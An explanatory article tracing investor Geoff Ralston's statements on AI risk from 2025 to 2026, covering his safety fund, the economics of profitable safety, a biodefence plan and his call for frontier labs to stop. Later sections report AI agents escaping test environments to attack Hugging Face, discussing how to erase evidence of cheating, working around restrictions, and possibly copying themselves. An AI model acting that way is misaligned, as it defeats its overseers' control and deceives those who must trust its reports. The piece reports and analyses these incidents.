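# Geoff Ralston's public statements on AI risk, 2025 to 2026

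## 2025: Ralston launches a safety fund and argues that safety can pay

Geoff Ralston is an investor and consumer software entrepreneur. From early 2019 until the end of 2022, he was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup accelerator that gives very young companies money and coaching in return for shares. According to *Geoff Ralston*, a profile by INSEAD, his business school, he and his team built RocketMail, one of the first email services on the web. Yahoo bought it in 1997 and turned it into Yahoo Mail, and Ralston rose to become Yahoo's chief product officer. He joined Y Combinator as a partner in 2011 and has personally invested in more than 100 startups.

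After Ralston stepped down, people kept inviting him to speak about startups. "But I would always just talk about AI," he said in TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026). In 2025 he used his own money to launch the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF), which invests in companies working on AI safety and security. Explaining why he chose a fund, he said, "I worked at YC for 12 years. I kind of have a hammer."

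SAIF launched during a dispute over how fast to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Accelerationists want it built as fast as possible and mock their opponents as "decels". Those opponents fear misuse, which means people using AI to do harm, such as making a pathogen, and loss of control, which means people can no longer correct, contain or shut down a system. Much of their worry is about alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. They call a risk catastrophic if the harm could match a severe pandemic or worse, and existential if humanity's survival or future is at stake. Some also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the development of the next. This could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all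 intellectual work.

### What the fund offers

McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that SAIF's standard first investment is $100,000, with a valuation cap of $10 million. The fund's name is a pun on SAFE, the "simple agreement for future equity" through which it invests. Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The cap means that SAIF's money converts as though the company were worth at most $10 million, even if later investors value it higher, so $100,000 buys roughly 1%.

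Founders also get weekly office hours with Ralston and coaching on applying to Y Combinator. A listing on the Effective Altruism website, *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, also mentions introductions to investors and corporate partners. Ralston would not tell McKay how large the fund was, who backed it or how many startups it would support. By August 2026 the fund had invested in nearly 30 companies, according to TIME. If each had received only the standard cheque, the total would be about $3 million, which is very little by the standards of AI investment.

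(The fund shares its initials with the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that runs international dialogues between scientists on extreme AI risk, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains. The two are separate organisations.)

### "Accelerating Safely", April 2025

Ralston announced SAIF in *Accelerating Safely*, a short post on his own newsletter, and the press reported the launch on 17 April 2025. He states his premise at the start and doesn't argue for it: AI will dominate the future, and "Whether or not to accelerate into that future is no longer the question." He says the remaining question is whether "we" can accelerate safely.

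Ralston makes two claims here. He forecasts that AI development will keep speeding up whatever the doubters do, and he concludes that asking whether it *should* speed up is a waste of time. The conclusion could be wrong even if the forecast is right, because governments or the leading labs acting together might be able to slow development, though no single investor can. Ralston reopened the question in November 2026, when he asked frontier developers to stop. In April 2025, though, the premise made a small fund look sensible, because if the pace is fixed, the only thing left to influence is what else gets built, and $100,000 cheques can influence that.

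Ralston also writes that "safe" has become "a loaded term in today's AI discourse", which he finds unfortunate because safe and secure software "shouldn't be controversial—it should be foundational." He doesn't explain why the word became loaded, but the reason is probably partly political. Two months earlier, US Vice President JD Vance had said at the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" (quoted in Transformer, 2025). *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (Harrison, 2025) quotes Vance's reasoning that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the regulation would benefit the people or the incumbent.

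Vance used "safety" to mean a kind of regulation that big companies might welcome because it burdens smaller rivals, while Ralston used it to mean a property of software that a customer would like to have. Vance's suspicion doesn't apply to a small investment in a startup. But Ralston's comparison with secure software doesn't answer Vance, since many people want secure software but oppose laws about it.

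Ralston calls AI's potential "unquestionable" and adds that "the possibility remains that AI technology could lead to devastating, even ultimate harm." "Ultimate" presumably means human extinction or something close to it. The claim is modest, since he says only that such harm is possible and gives no mechanism, probability or date.

The sentence after it is less so: "The most fervent techno-optimists and most fearful pessimists agree on this basic point." As written, this is false. The investor Marc Andreessen is among the most fervent techno-optimists, and in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error. In the same essay, he accepted that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. A weaker version of Ralston's claim therefore looks defensible, since many optimists grant that misuse could be serious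 and the disagreement is mostly about loss of control and extinction.

Two people can agree that ultimate harm is possible and still want very different policies, if one puts the chance at one in a million and the other at one in three. By November, Ralston was describing a part of Silicon Valley whose attitude was "no holds barred, no guardrails allowed", which is hard to reconcile with the common ground he had claimed in April.

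The post lists six kinds of product Ralston wanted founders to build. The dangers in the right-hand column are an interpretation, not part of his list.

| What Ralston asked for | The danger it answers |
|---|---|
| Much better information security | Attacks on computers, including theft of AI models |
| Ways for consumers to identify disinformation | Cheap, convincing falsehoods in large quantities |
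| Tools that improve advanced models' alignment or interpretability | Models that pursue goals nobody intended, for reasons nobody can see |
| Superhuman forecasting tools | Leaders who fail to see a crisis coming |
| Advance warning of biothreats or new pathogens | An outbreak, natural or deliberate, that health agencies notice too late |
| Better negotiation tools for trade and treaties | Conflict between states, or a failure to agree on common rules |

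Only one row is about changing AI models themselves. It mentions interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. The other rows describe ways to make the world around the models more resilient, and most would be worth pursuing even if AI turned out to be harmless. Two of them, forecasting and negotiation, are also powerful capabilities, and a superhuman forecaster would help an aggressor as readily as a peacemaker. Ralston doesn't discuss this in the post.

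### The Sure Shot Entrepreneur, June 2025

Ralston's next substantial statement was a 34-minute podcast interview, released on 10 June 2025. The following account is based on the episode notes, Metacast's *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025), which are in the podcast's words rather than his.

According to the notes, Ralston described AI as a set of entities that will reshape how people work, live and relate to each other, and explained why he doesn't see it as "just" a tool. One segment covers the difference between tools and intelligent agents, described in the notes as "subtle but profound".

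The distinction between tools and agents matters for safety because agents add the risk of losing control. A hammer does nothing until someone picks it up, so its dangers are accidents and misuse, and the remedies are familiar: better design, training and laws against assault. An agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, and it may take steps that nobody wanted. This also weakens the comparison with secure software that Ralston had made in April, because a computer system can be perfectly secure against outsiders while a misaligned agent runs on it.

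Coeus Collective's undated interview essay *The AGI Mirror* hints at why he thinks this way. In the essay's paraphrase, Ralston suspects that machine and human thought may differ less than people assume, and he doubts the common sceptical argument that language models only predict plausible text and don't really think. He may be right, but the safety worry doesn't depend on it. A system can be hard to control without thinking at all like a person, and resembling human thought wouldn't by itself give a system goals of its own.

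The podcast also covered who wins and who loses in an AI-driven future, what investors should do about it, and whether people can "still design a utopian future with AI". The notes list these questions without answers, but they show that Ralston was willing to discuss problems that safety products wouldn't address. Even if perfectly safe AI did all the work, there would still be the questions of who benefits and what people would choose to do with themselves. The last segment covered the second of these questions.

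Ralston advised founders that safety startups with a mission still need product-market fit, meaning enough customers who want the product to keep the company alive. This advice is important to the argument he published that autumn.

### The argument that safety can pay, November 2025

Ralston made his fullest case in an opinion article for the newsletter Transformer. Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round* lists the article among that week's pieces, and the newsletter promoted both on social media on 21 November 2025, so the article dates from the week ending that day.

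It begins with the quarrel. In parts of Silicon Valley, Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, writes, "safety" has become a dirty word, "on par with 'regulation' and 'cubicle.'" His example is the investor Peter Thiel, who he says has suggested that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down, may be the antichrist. Ralston's proposed cure is to "make safety profitable". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

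1. Safety creates trust, and people adopt a risky technology widely only once they trust it.
2. Aviation went through this. An estimated five billion passengers boarded planes in the previous year "without a second thought", after decades of work on making flight safe.
3. So did the internet. Cybersecurity is a $300 billion industry, and in his view it makes the online economy possible and doesn't slow it down.
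4. AI will follow the same pattern: "Unless we mitigate its risks, the acceleration everyone wants will stall."
5. Companies that reduce those risks will therefore find customers, and investors can back them for the returns.

Three SAIF investments illustrate the last step. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to assure organisations of where in the world AI inference (running a trained model) takes place. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents so businesses feel more confident about deploying them. Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to protect small businesses from digital attacks in real time.

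Ralston seems broadly right to link trust with adoption. The same month, the journalist Hashim made a political version of the point in *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*, warning AI developers and venture capitalists to rein in their behaviour "lest they lose what public support they have left." Ralston overreaches when he writes that the idea of safety slowing progress "exists only in the heads of a few hyperventilating accelerationists." Some safety measures do slow progress, such as holding back a model for three months of testing. The better claim is that such delays can pay for themselves if more people end up using the product.

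Aviation is also an awkward precedent for a market remedy. Ralston credits "decades of innovation and meticulous work" and leaves out the regulators. In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the federal government in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Industry leaders had pushed for the law because they believed flying would never become a big business until the public thought it was safe. This history supports Ralston's point about trust, but it also suggests that companies sometimes need a government to make that trust possible.

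Passengers trust planes because crashes are visible, rare and counted, and millions of flights have produced a record that anyone can check. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record, so a careful AI developer and a reckless one may look equally trustworthy until a catastrophe happens. Companies earn trust by preventing the failures that customers see often.

### Who would pay?

Suppose a company faces a 2% chance each year of a data breach that would cost it $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000 a year. A startup sells a tool that halves that chance for $50,000 a year. The tool reduces the company's breach losses by an average of $100,000 a year, so the company buys it and the startup earns revenue.

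Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI-assisted pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. Another startup can cut that risk by a tenth for $100 million a year. That would save the world an expected $1 billion a year, ten times the price. But a company that bears one hundred-thousandth of the damage would save only $10,000 a year, so it won't pay $100 million. If 100,000 such companies each paid $1,000, all of them would come out ahead, but each would do better still by letting the others pay, since the protection covers everyone regardless.

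These figures are invented, and the example isn't Ralston's. In general, let $L$ be the total loss, $\Delta p$ the amount by which a product lowers the loss's probability, $c$ the product's cost and $s$ the share of the loss that falls on the buyer. The world gains if $\Delta p \, L > c$, but the buyer gains only if $s \, \Delta p \, L > c$. The share $s$ can be close to 1 for a data breach, but in a pandemic it is close to zero for every private buyer.

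The argument applies differently to each of Ralston's three companies. It works for Chimera, which sells protection against losses that fall mostly on the customer. The AI Underwriting Company can raise $s$ through insurance. If a business has to pay for harm that its AI agents do to others, it has a reason to buy safer agents, and its insurer has a reason to insist on them. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the prospect of a trillion-dollar claim deters it no more than the prospect of bankruptcy. Lucid's natural customers would include organisations that must keep their data in a particular country. If so, a law creates much of the demand, and regulation helps Lucid make a profit.

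A government can also be the buyer, because it can tax everyone who benefits. Early warning of new pathogens, one of the products on Ralston's April list, would most likely be sold this way. It is hard to think of a private customer who would pay what it is worth.

The little evidence from the following year fits the pattern. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) reported in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that startups were more worried about cybersecurity than existential risk. The model-makers were also seeking cybersecurity revenue, which supports Ralston's claim that protection sells but means small companies may have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that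 investigated the breach, was running on a $36 million grant, and that much of the next round of such philanthropy depended on AI companies' stock market listings.

That dependence is one reason to want commercial safety work. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nonprofits are fragile because a few grantmakers decide whether they survive and the pool of grants is tiny compared with what companies can raise. Another LessWrong essay, *AI safety needs startups*, argues that companies are better placed than charities to build monitoring into sensitive industries, or to catch users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards as they happen.

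The second essay also quotes a common objection, that such companies have seldom stayed true to their mission and "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse." Its author replies that there are too few examples to judge by. The arithmetic above suggests a reason to expect some drift even among sincere founders, because a startup that has to find paying customers will move towards the harms its customers suffer. Ralston's advice about product-market fit and his promise in the launch post to help founders "make something their customers want" both push startups in that direction.

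He doesn't really confront this in the article. He answers the question of whether AI safety companies can become profitable, enduring businesses with "They must", explaining that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". That may be a good reason to hope that such businesses succeed, but it isn't evidence that they will.

### The limit Ralston sets himself

Near the end, Ralston concedes that AI capabilities "are advancing faster than oversight capacity" and that some of the gravest dangers "are unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions." He names three: existential threats from misaligned systems, "authoritarian lock-in through ubiquitous surveillance", and the social fragmentation that follows when people no longer share a sense of what is real. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research into alignment and governance to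 address them.

Markets fall short on the three risks for different reasons. Misalignment is closest to the pandemic example. An AI lab will pay for tools that make its models more reliable, since unreliable models lose customers, but it would bear only a small share of the harm if a model escaped everyone's control. With surveillance, the market rewards what Ralston fears, because authoritarian governments will pay for it and a startup could profit by supplying it. Fragmentation lies in between. People may pay to check a suspicious video, and SAIF has invested in fact verification, but a shared reality isn't something a person can buy individually.

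The concession covers most of what "ultimate harm" could have meant in April. The profit argument still applies to a smaller set of real problems, such as hacked businesses, unreliable agents and uninsured losses. SAIF later shifted its emphasis towards catastrophic risk, after its team became, as Ralston told TIME, "a little less optimistic" that they were making a difference.

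## 2026: Ralston criticises the AI labs and turns to biological threats

On 27 August 2026 TIME named Ralston among the 100 most influential people in AI. In the four-paragraph profile by Tharin Pillay, Ralston is much harsher about AI labs than he was in 2025, when he mostly criticised accelerationists.

TIME's profile paraphrases Ralston as believing that today's AI systems have minds that people only partly understand, and that future systems may escape human control. The word "minds" may be Pillay's or Ralston's, but the concern doesn't depend on it. Developers can test how a model behaves but can understand only part of what happens inside it, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a machine they had designed piece by piece. If a later, more capable system resists correction, they may not get a chance to fix their mistake.

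### "Incredibly irresponsible"

"For the most part, every frontier lab is being incredibly irresponsible", Ralston told TIME, "in some cases with the absolute best intentions." An ellipsis separates the two halves of the quotation, so he may have said more in between. It isn't clear whether "for the most part" means that a few labs are exceptions or that every lab is irresponsible in most of what it does.

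Ralston names no lab or practice in the profile, and he doesn't say what a responsible lab would do. He may mean that the labs are careless, for example that they test too little or release models too early, which a lab could fix by taking more care. Or he may mean that nobody knows how to make a much more capable system safe, so trying to build one is irresponsible however careful the lab is, and more testing with today's methods wouldn't change that.

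The remark about good intentions fits better with the idea that building such systems is itself reckless. Many people at the labs think somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so careful people should build it first. Each lab can believe this sincerely, and as a result they all hurry. In November, in *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asked frontier developers to give up the work and didn't exempt the careful ones. The charge of recklessness also covers OpenAI, co-founded by Sam Altman, Ralston's predecessor as president of Y Combinator.

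Other critics have been more specific. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published grades for eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. The institute chose the criteria, but a panel of outside experts did the grading.

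The AI labs say that when AI starts doing much of their research, they will redirect resources to alignment and security. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, identified a gap in this promise in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025. According to Wiblin, who interviewed her, no lab has committed to a figure for how much of its AI labour it would redirect. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has kept its promise, and labs would have to keep it just when competition was fiercest.

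Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research nonprofit Resolution, discussed what might go wrong with the companies' plans on the same podcast in June 2026. His interviewer, Reed, summarised the alarming part as the fact that "nobody has a strong argument" that the approach will work. This is only one expert's judgement, but it gives Ralston's charge a definite meaning, namely that the labs are going ahead with something they can't show to be safe.

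The labs would point to their existing safety work, some of the most extensive of which is in biology. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Owens (2026) reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that by August 2026 the company was not giving general users access to protein design and other research biology in its most capable model. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a plan to give qualified defenders trusted access to its models, speed up medical countermeasures and build earlier warning systems.

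Withholding a capability that customers want costs a lab money, so these measures are some evidence that the labs aren't simply careless. They don't show that the labs can control the systems they hope to build next. Harvard's Belfer Center calls safeguards on frontier models "mostly voluntary", and Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary measures aren't enough and that governments should decide in advance which warning signs will trigger action.

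### From startups to philanthropy

Ralston had been working on the problem through SAIF and its nearly 30 investments. Pillay doesn't report why the fund's team became "a little less optimistic" and turned towards catastrophic risk. One likely reason is that markets pay badly for protection against the worst dangers, as Ralston had conceded in 2025. Another is that a few dozen very young companies can do little about how a frontier lab trains its models.

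Ralston was already interested in biological threats before 2026. In April 2025 he asked for startups that give early warning of biothreats, and Metacast lists biosafety among the topics of his podcast interview that June. In 2026 he took a different approach, launching a nonprofit to help develop the Bio Action Plan. TIME describes the plan as a call for $2.5 billion in philanthropic investment, which is roughly 800 times the total of SAIF's standard cheques.

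Some private money goes into biodefence. The startup Valthos raised $30 million in 2025, and OpenAI led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against engineered pathogens. But these companies' biggest potential customers are governments, which may not buy in large quantities until after a pandemic.

Ralston compares navigating the future of AI to "walking a tightrope" over a precipice. In Pillay's paraphrase, he thinks people will need to use whatever leverage they have to get across. He admits that he has held back from using one form of leverage, speaking publicly. So far he has found it easier to "sacrifice dollars on the altar of making a better future" than to give up the comfort of being a fairly private person, and he says "maybe that's a failing."

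### The Bio Action Plan

The fullest public description of the plan comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs researchers with mentors in AI safety. Ralston and Charlie Petty are recruiting fellows there. Petty co-heads Intercept, a $500 million fund that grew out of the payments company Stripe and aims to reduce respiratory infections. The five-year plan is based on the view that AI and cheaper biotechnology are lowering the barriers to engineering dangerous pathogens faster than defences are improving. It is also based on the view that "the defensive technologies largely already exist" and the world lacks only fast, coordinated deployment.

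The plan has eleven priorities, each with year-by-year milestones, under three pillars. The examples below explain how some of the measures work.

| Pillar | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Screening of DNA orders, checks on customers, safeguards on AI models used for biology | A company that makes DNA to order compares each request with known dangerous sequences and verifies who is asking |
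| Detect | Early warning and diagnostics that work for any pathogen | A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a wastewater sample and looks for anything that is spreading quickly, even if nobody has seen it before |
| Defend | Rapid drugs and vaccines, protection for workers, safer buildings, coordination of the response | Power and water workers have good respirators ready, so essential services keep running before a vaccine exists |

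The pillars resemble "Delay, Detect, Defend", an earlier strategy by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which Founders Pledge's *SecureBio* describes. "Delay" is a more modest aim than "Prevent". Aiming to delay the spread of a dangerous capability means accepting that it may spread eventually, which makes the other two pillars more important. However, the measures under "Prevent" would probably only delay a patient and well-funded state.

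The plan is unfinished. In an earlier version of the listing, MATS called it a living document and a public progress tracker, meant to coordinate philanthropists, industry and governments. The fellows' work includes exploring what to add or change. Ralston and Petty also want someone with a founder's outlook to help build an organisation that can carry out the plan.

Almost all of this addresses misuse, although Ralston's harshest words in the profile are about the labs and his deepest worry is losing control of AI. Focusing on biological threats still makes sense for someone who can't make a lab change course, because better detection and cleaner indoor air protect people whatever the labs do. They would also reduce the harm from biological weapons, which an AI system outside human control might use.

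### How much AI helps a novice

Making a pathogen takes knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. There is now strong evidence that AI supplies the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it supplies the skill.

Two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024 found that people playing the part of attackers did not make statistically significantly better plans with a language model than with a search engine. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models and the internet were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9) on eight groups of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. All the work was on a computer, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Experts with only the internet also attempted four of the eight groups, and the novices with language models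 beat them on three.

About 90% of the novices with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is better evidence for Ralston's criticism of the labs than anything he cites in the profile, though it concerns the models of the time, not the stricter limits Anthropic described in August. The labs may not be able to fix this alone. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that developers can't build meaningful safeguards unless the government shares what it knows about biological threats.

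Between June and August 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work, as opposed to planning it. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Their tasks were safe stand-ins for skills that a virologist needs. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, one of the individual tasks, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though chance could explain the gap. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

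The trial doesn't prove that AI is harmless here, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It does show that a good score on screen can be a poor guide to what someone manages in the lab, which is the main reason to doubt the plan's premise. Researchers at the University of Virginia are studying the same gap with a $3.4 million grant, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

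The models in that trial are also more than a year old. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite tests by the nonprofit SecureBio in which newer models outperformed experts at working out why laboratory procedures went wrong, which is the help a struggling novice needs most. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 report on AI bioweapons from the research institute RAND, told Owens that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". On this evidence, the plan seems right that the barriers are falling, but nobody has measured how far they have fallen for someone doing the work by hand.

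### Are the defences really slower?

Scharfman and Strahle's reason is that an AI model can improve within months and reach millions of users at once, while air filters, respirators and vaccine factories are physical things that somebody has to build and install. AI can also help defenders, for example by designing vaccines, but a vaccine still needs trials and manufacturing. This supports the plan's emphasis on deploying what already exists.

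The Belfer Center finds that requirements to screen DNA orders don't cover the whole private market in the United States, and that outbreak detection is too reactive. Philanthropists can pay for more detection and for screening software, but only a law can make every company use the software. Without one, a buyer refused by one company can try another.

RAND recommends protecting some of the biological tools and data that researchers now share freely, but Owens notes that this could slow medical progress. Guerra's answer is tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* raises the concern that AI will cause more accidents by bringing more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories into advanced biology. Checks designed to catch malicious customers may miss a well-meaning amateur, but detection and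 protective equipment would work equally well against accidents and attacks.

The plan would cost an average of $500 million a year. For comparison, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million for a new British laboratory in October. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) found that only £100 million of this was public money, and that OpenAI and Anthropic's share would come as credits and model access instead of cash.

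Whether $500 million a year is good value depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose an engineered epidemic would cost the world $1 trillion, well below most estimates for COVID-19. The plan would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 0.05 percentage points.

Expert forecasts suggest that a cut of that size is possible. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by the time the institute published. The experts thought that mandatory screening of DNA orders, together with stronger safeguards on AI labs' models, could reduce the figure to 0.4%. These figures are judgements, but even a small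 part of that fall would justify the money. Both measures appear under the plan's first pillar and depend on governments and AI labs agreeing to act.

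## November 2026: Ralston asks frontier AI developers to stop

On 18 November 2026 Ralston published *Stop!*, a short post addressed to "everyone building frontier AI". He told them, "Humanity's future is not yours to gamble with", and asked them to stop before a model "irretrievably takes control". By contrast, in April 2025 he had written that whether to accelerate was "no longer the question".

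Insiders had been issuing similar warnings all autumn. In September Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, replied, "Jacob is correct", according to Thompson (2026) in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder then joined the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others in publishing a white paper. In one of its scenarios, AI that automates its own development makes a year's advances in a few weeks, according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence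 explosion"*.

On the day of Ralston's post, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and says it "is not a safe AI company". The Future of Life Institute backed the statement the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The statement's signatories include Ralston, who had named no lab when he criticised them all in TIME, as well as Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. Soares and Verdon could both sign because the statement condemns one company and doesn't ask for a pause. In his own post, Ralston names no company and asks all of them to stop.

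### What he wants stopped

Ralston argues that researchers are working towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), which could produce models too powerful for anyone to understand, test or control. He says nobody knows how to align models reliably, so nobody can be sure how such powerful models would act. If people lose control, they may never regain it. He says the work must wait for "clear evidence that the systems are safe", and adds, "We are nowhere close to that mark."

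The argument for stopping depends on the claim that control may be lost for good. Aircraft makers could learn from crashes, but developers who lost control for good could not, so they need the evidence beforehand. This is hard because the best evidence about a system usually comes from running it. Ralston doesn't say what would count as clear evidence, so a lab can't know when it may start again. It might be a mathematical argument, a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or a long record with weaker systems.

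He isn't quite consistent about what should stop either. He names RSI and "general superintelligence", but he also asks researchers to walk away from "building advanced AI", and he wants time to work out whether anyone can safely advance "general capabilities". A ban on RSI alone would still let a lab's human staff improve a general model by hand, which a ban on advancing general capabilities would forbid. He probably means the broader ban, since the only AI work he recommends is building specialised models and spreading the use of today's systems. He calls it a pause, though one that could last indefinitely.

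Ralston asks individual AI researchers to "just walk away". He doesn't ask a government to pass a law or a board to vote. "Each AI researcher who answers this call can make a vital difference", he writes.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies define RSI differently, according to the Associated Press's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Some count any contribution that AI makes to better models, while others count only AI that does the whole job by itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that models have helped write the code for their successors for years. By September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, where "leading" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. RSI looks like a gradual process that developers are already some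 way into, although Ralston writes of it as a "step" they haven't yet taken.

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

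If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$, so with $C$ fixed, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a factor of about 10, though this is very uncertain.

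Karthik Tadepalli doubts that computing power, $C$, stayed fixed, because a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour. With $C$ fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour. If $C$ doubles as well, twice the labour is enough. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. That is still a large share, but the change affects the remedy, because chips are easier to ration than ideas.

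This supports Ralston's premise that the labs are working towards RSI and getting closer. Whether the process will run out of control is a separate question. In Olson's summary, Hinton and his co-authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain, because scarce computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July to be low, though those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

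Ralston's fear that people will be unable to test future models has some support too. Two days after his post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Escapes, copies and "the speed of light"

Ralston writes that several labs have reported models getting around the controls meant to isolate them and "conducting successful attacks on external infrastructure". The clearest case is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Thompson recounts that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some about how to erase evidence of cheating. OpenAI later disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research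 model gained limited internet access. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction, and called the impact minimal.

The word "attacks" fits the Hugging Face case better than it fits most of the others. The two companies were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, according to Olson, and most weren't known to have caused real-world harm. But controls that the labs meant to hold failed against models much weaker than the ones Ralston fears. People could still step in afterwards in each case, and he worries about a model that wouldn't let them.

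His statement that neural networks "operate at the speed of light" is wrong if he means it literally. Electrical signals do travel at a large fraction of light speed, but a language model has to fetch its parameters from memory for every word or part of a word it writes. A chip that reads 5 terabytes a second takes 20 milliseconds to read a 100-gigabyte model once, and light travels 6,000 kilometres in that time. Models still read and write far faster than people, which is enough for his argument.

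Ralston also warns that models can multiply into "thousands or millions of identical copies". Hinton and his co-authors give a similar figure, writing that one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers once models reach expert level at research. But a developer owns data centres, whereas an escaped model would have to steal or rent its chips, and people could switch off any machine on which they found it. The model might be able to hide a few copies, but it would be hard to hide a million.

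### Chimpanzees and the burden of proof

Ralston answers the objection that nobody knows whether advanced AI will take control by arguing that this ignorance is itself the danger. He says people dominate the planet because of their superior knowledge, intelligence and technology, and nobody fears that chimpanzees will take over. Building superintelligence would put people in the chimpanzees' position, he argues, and "Once outclassed we will be forever outclassed."

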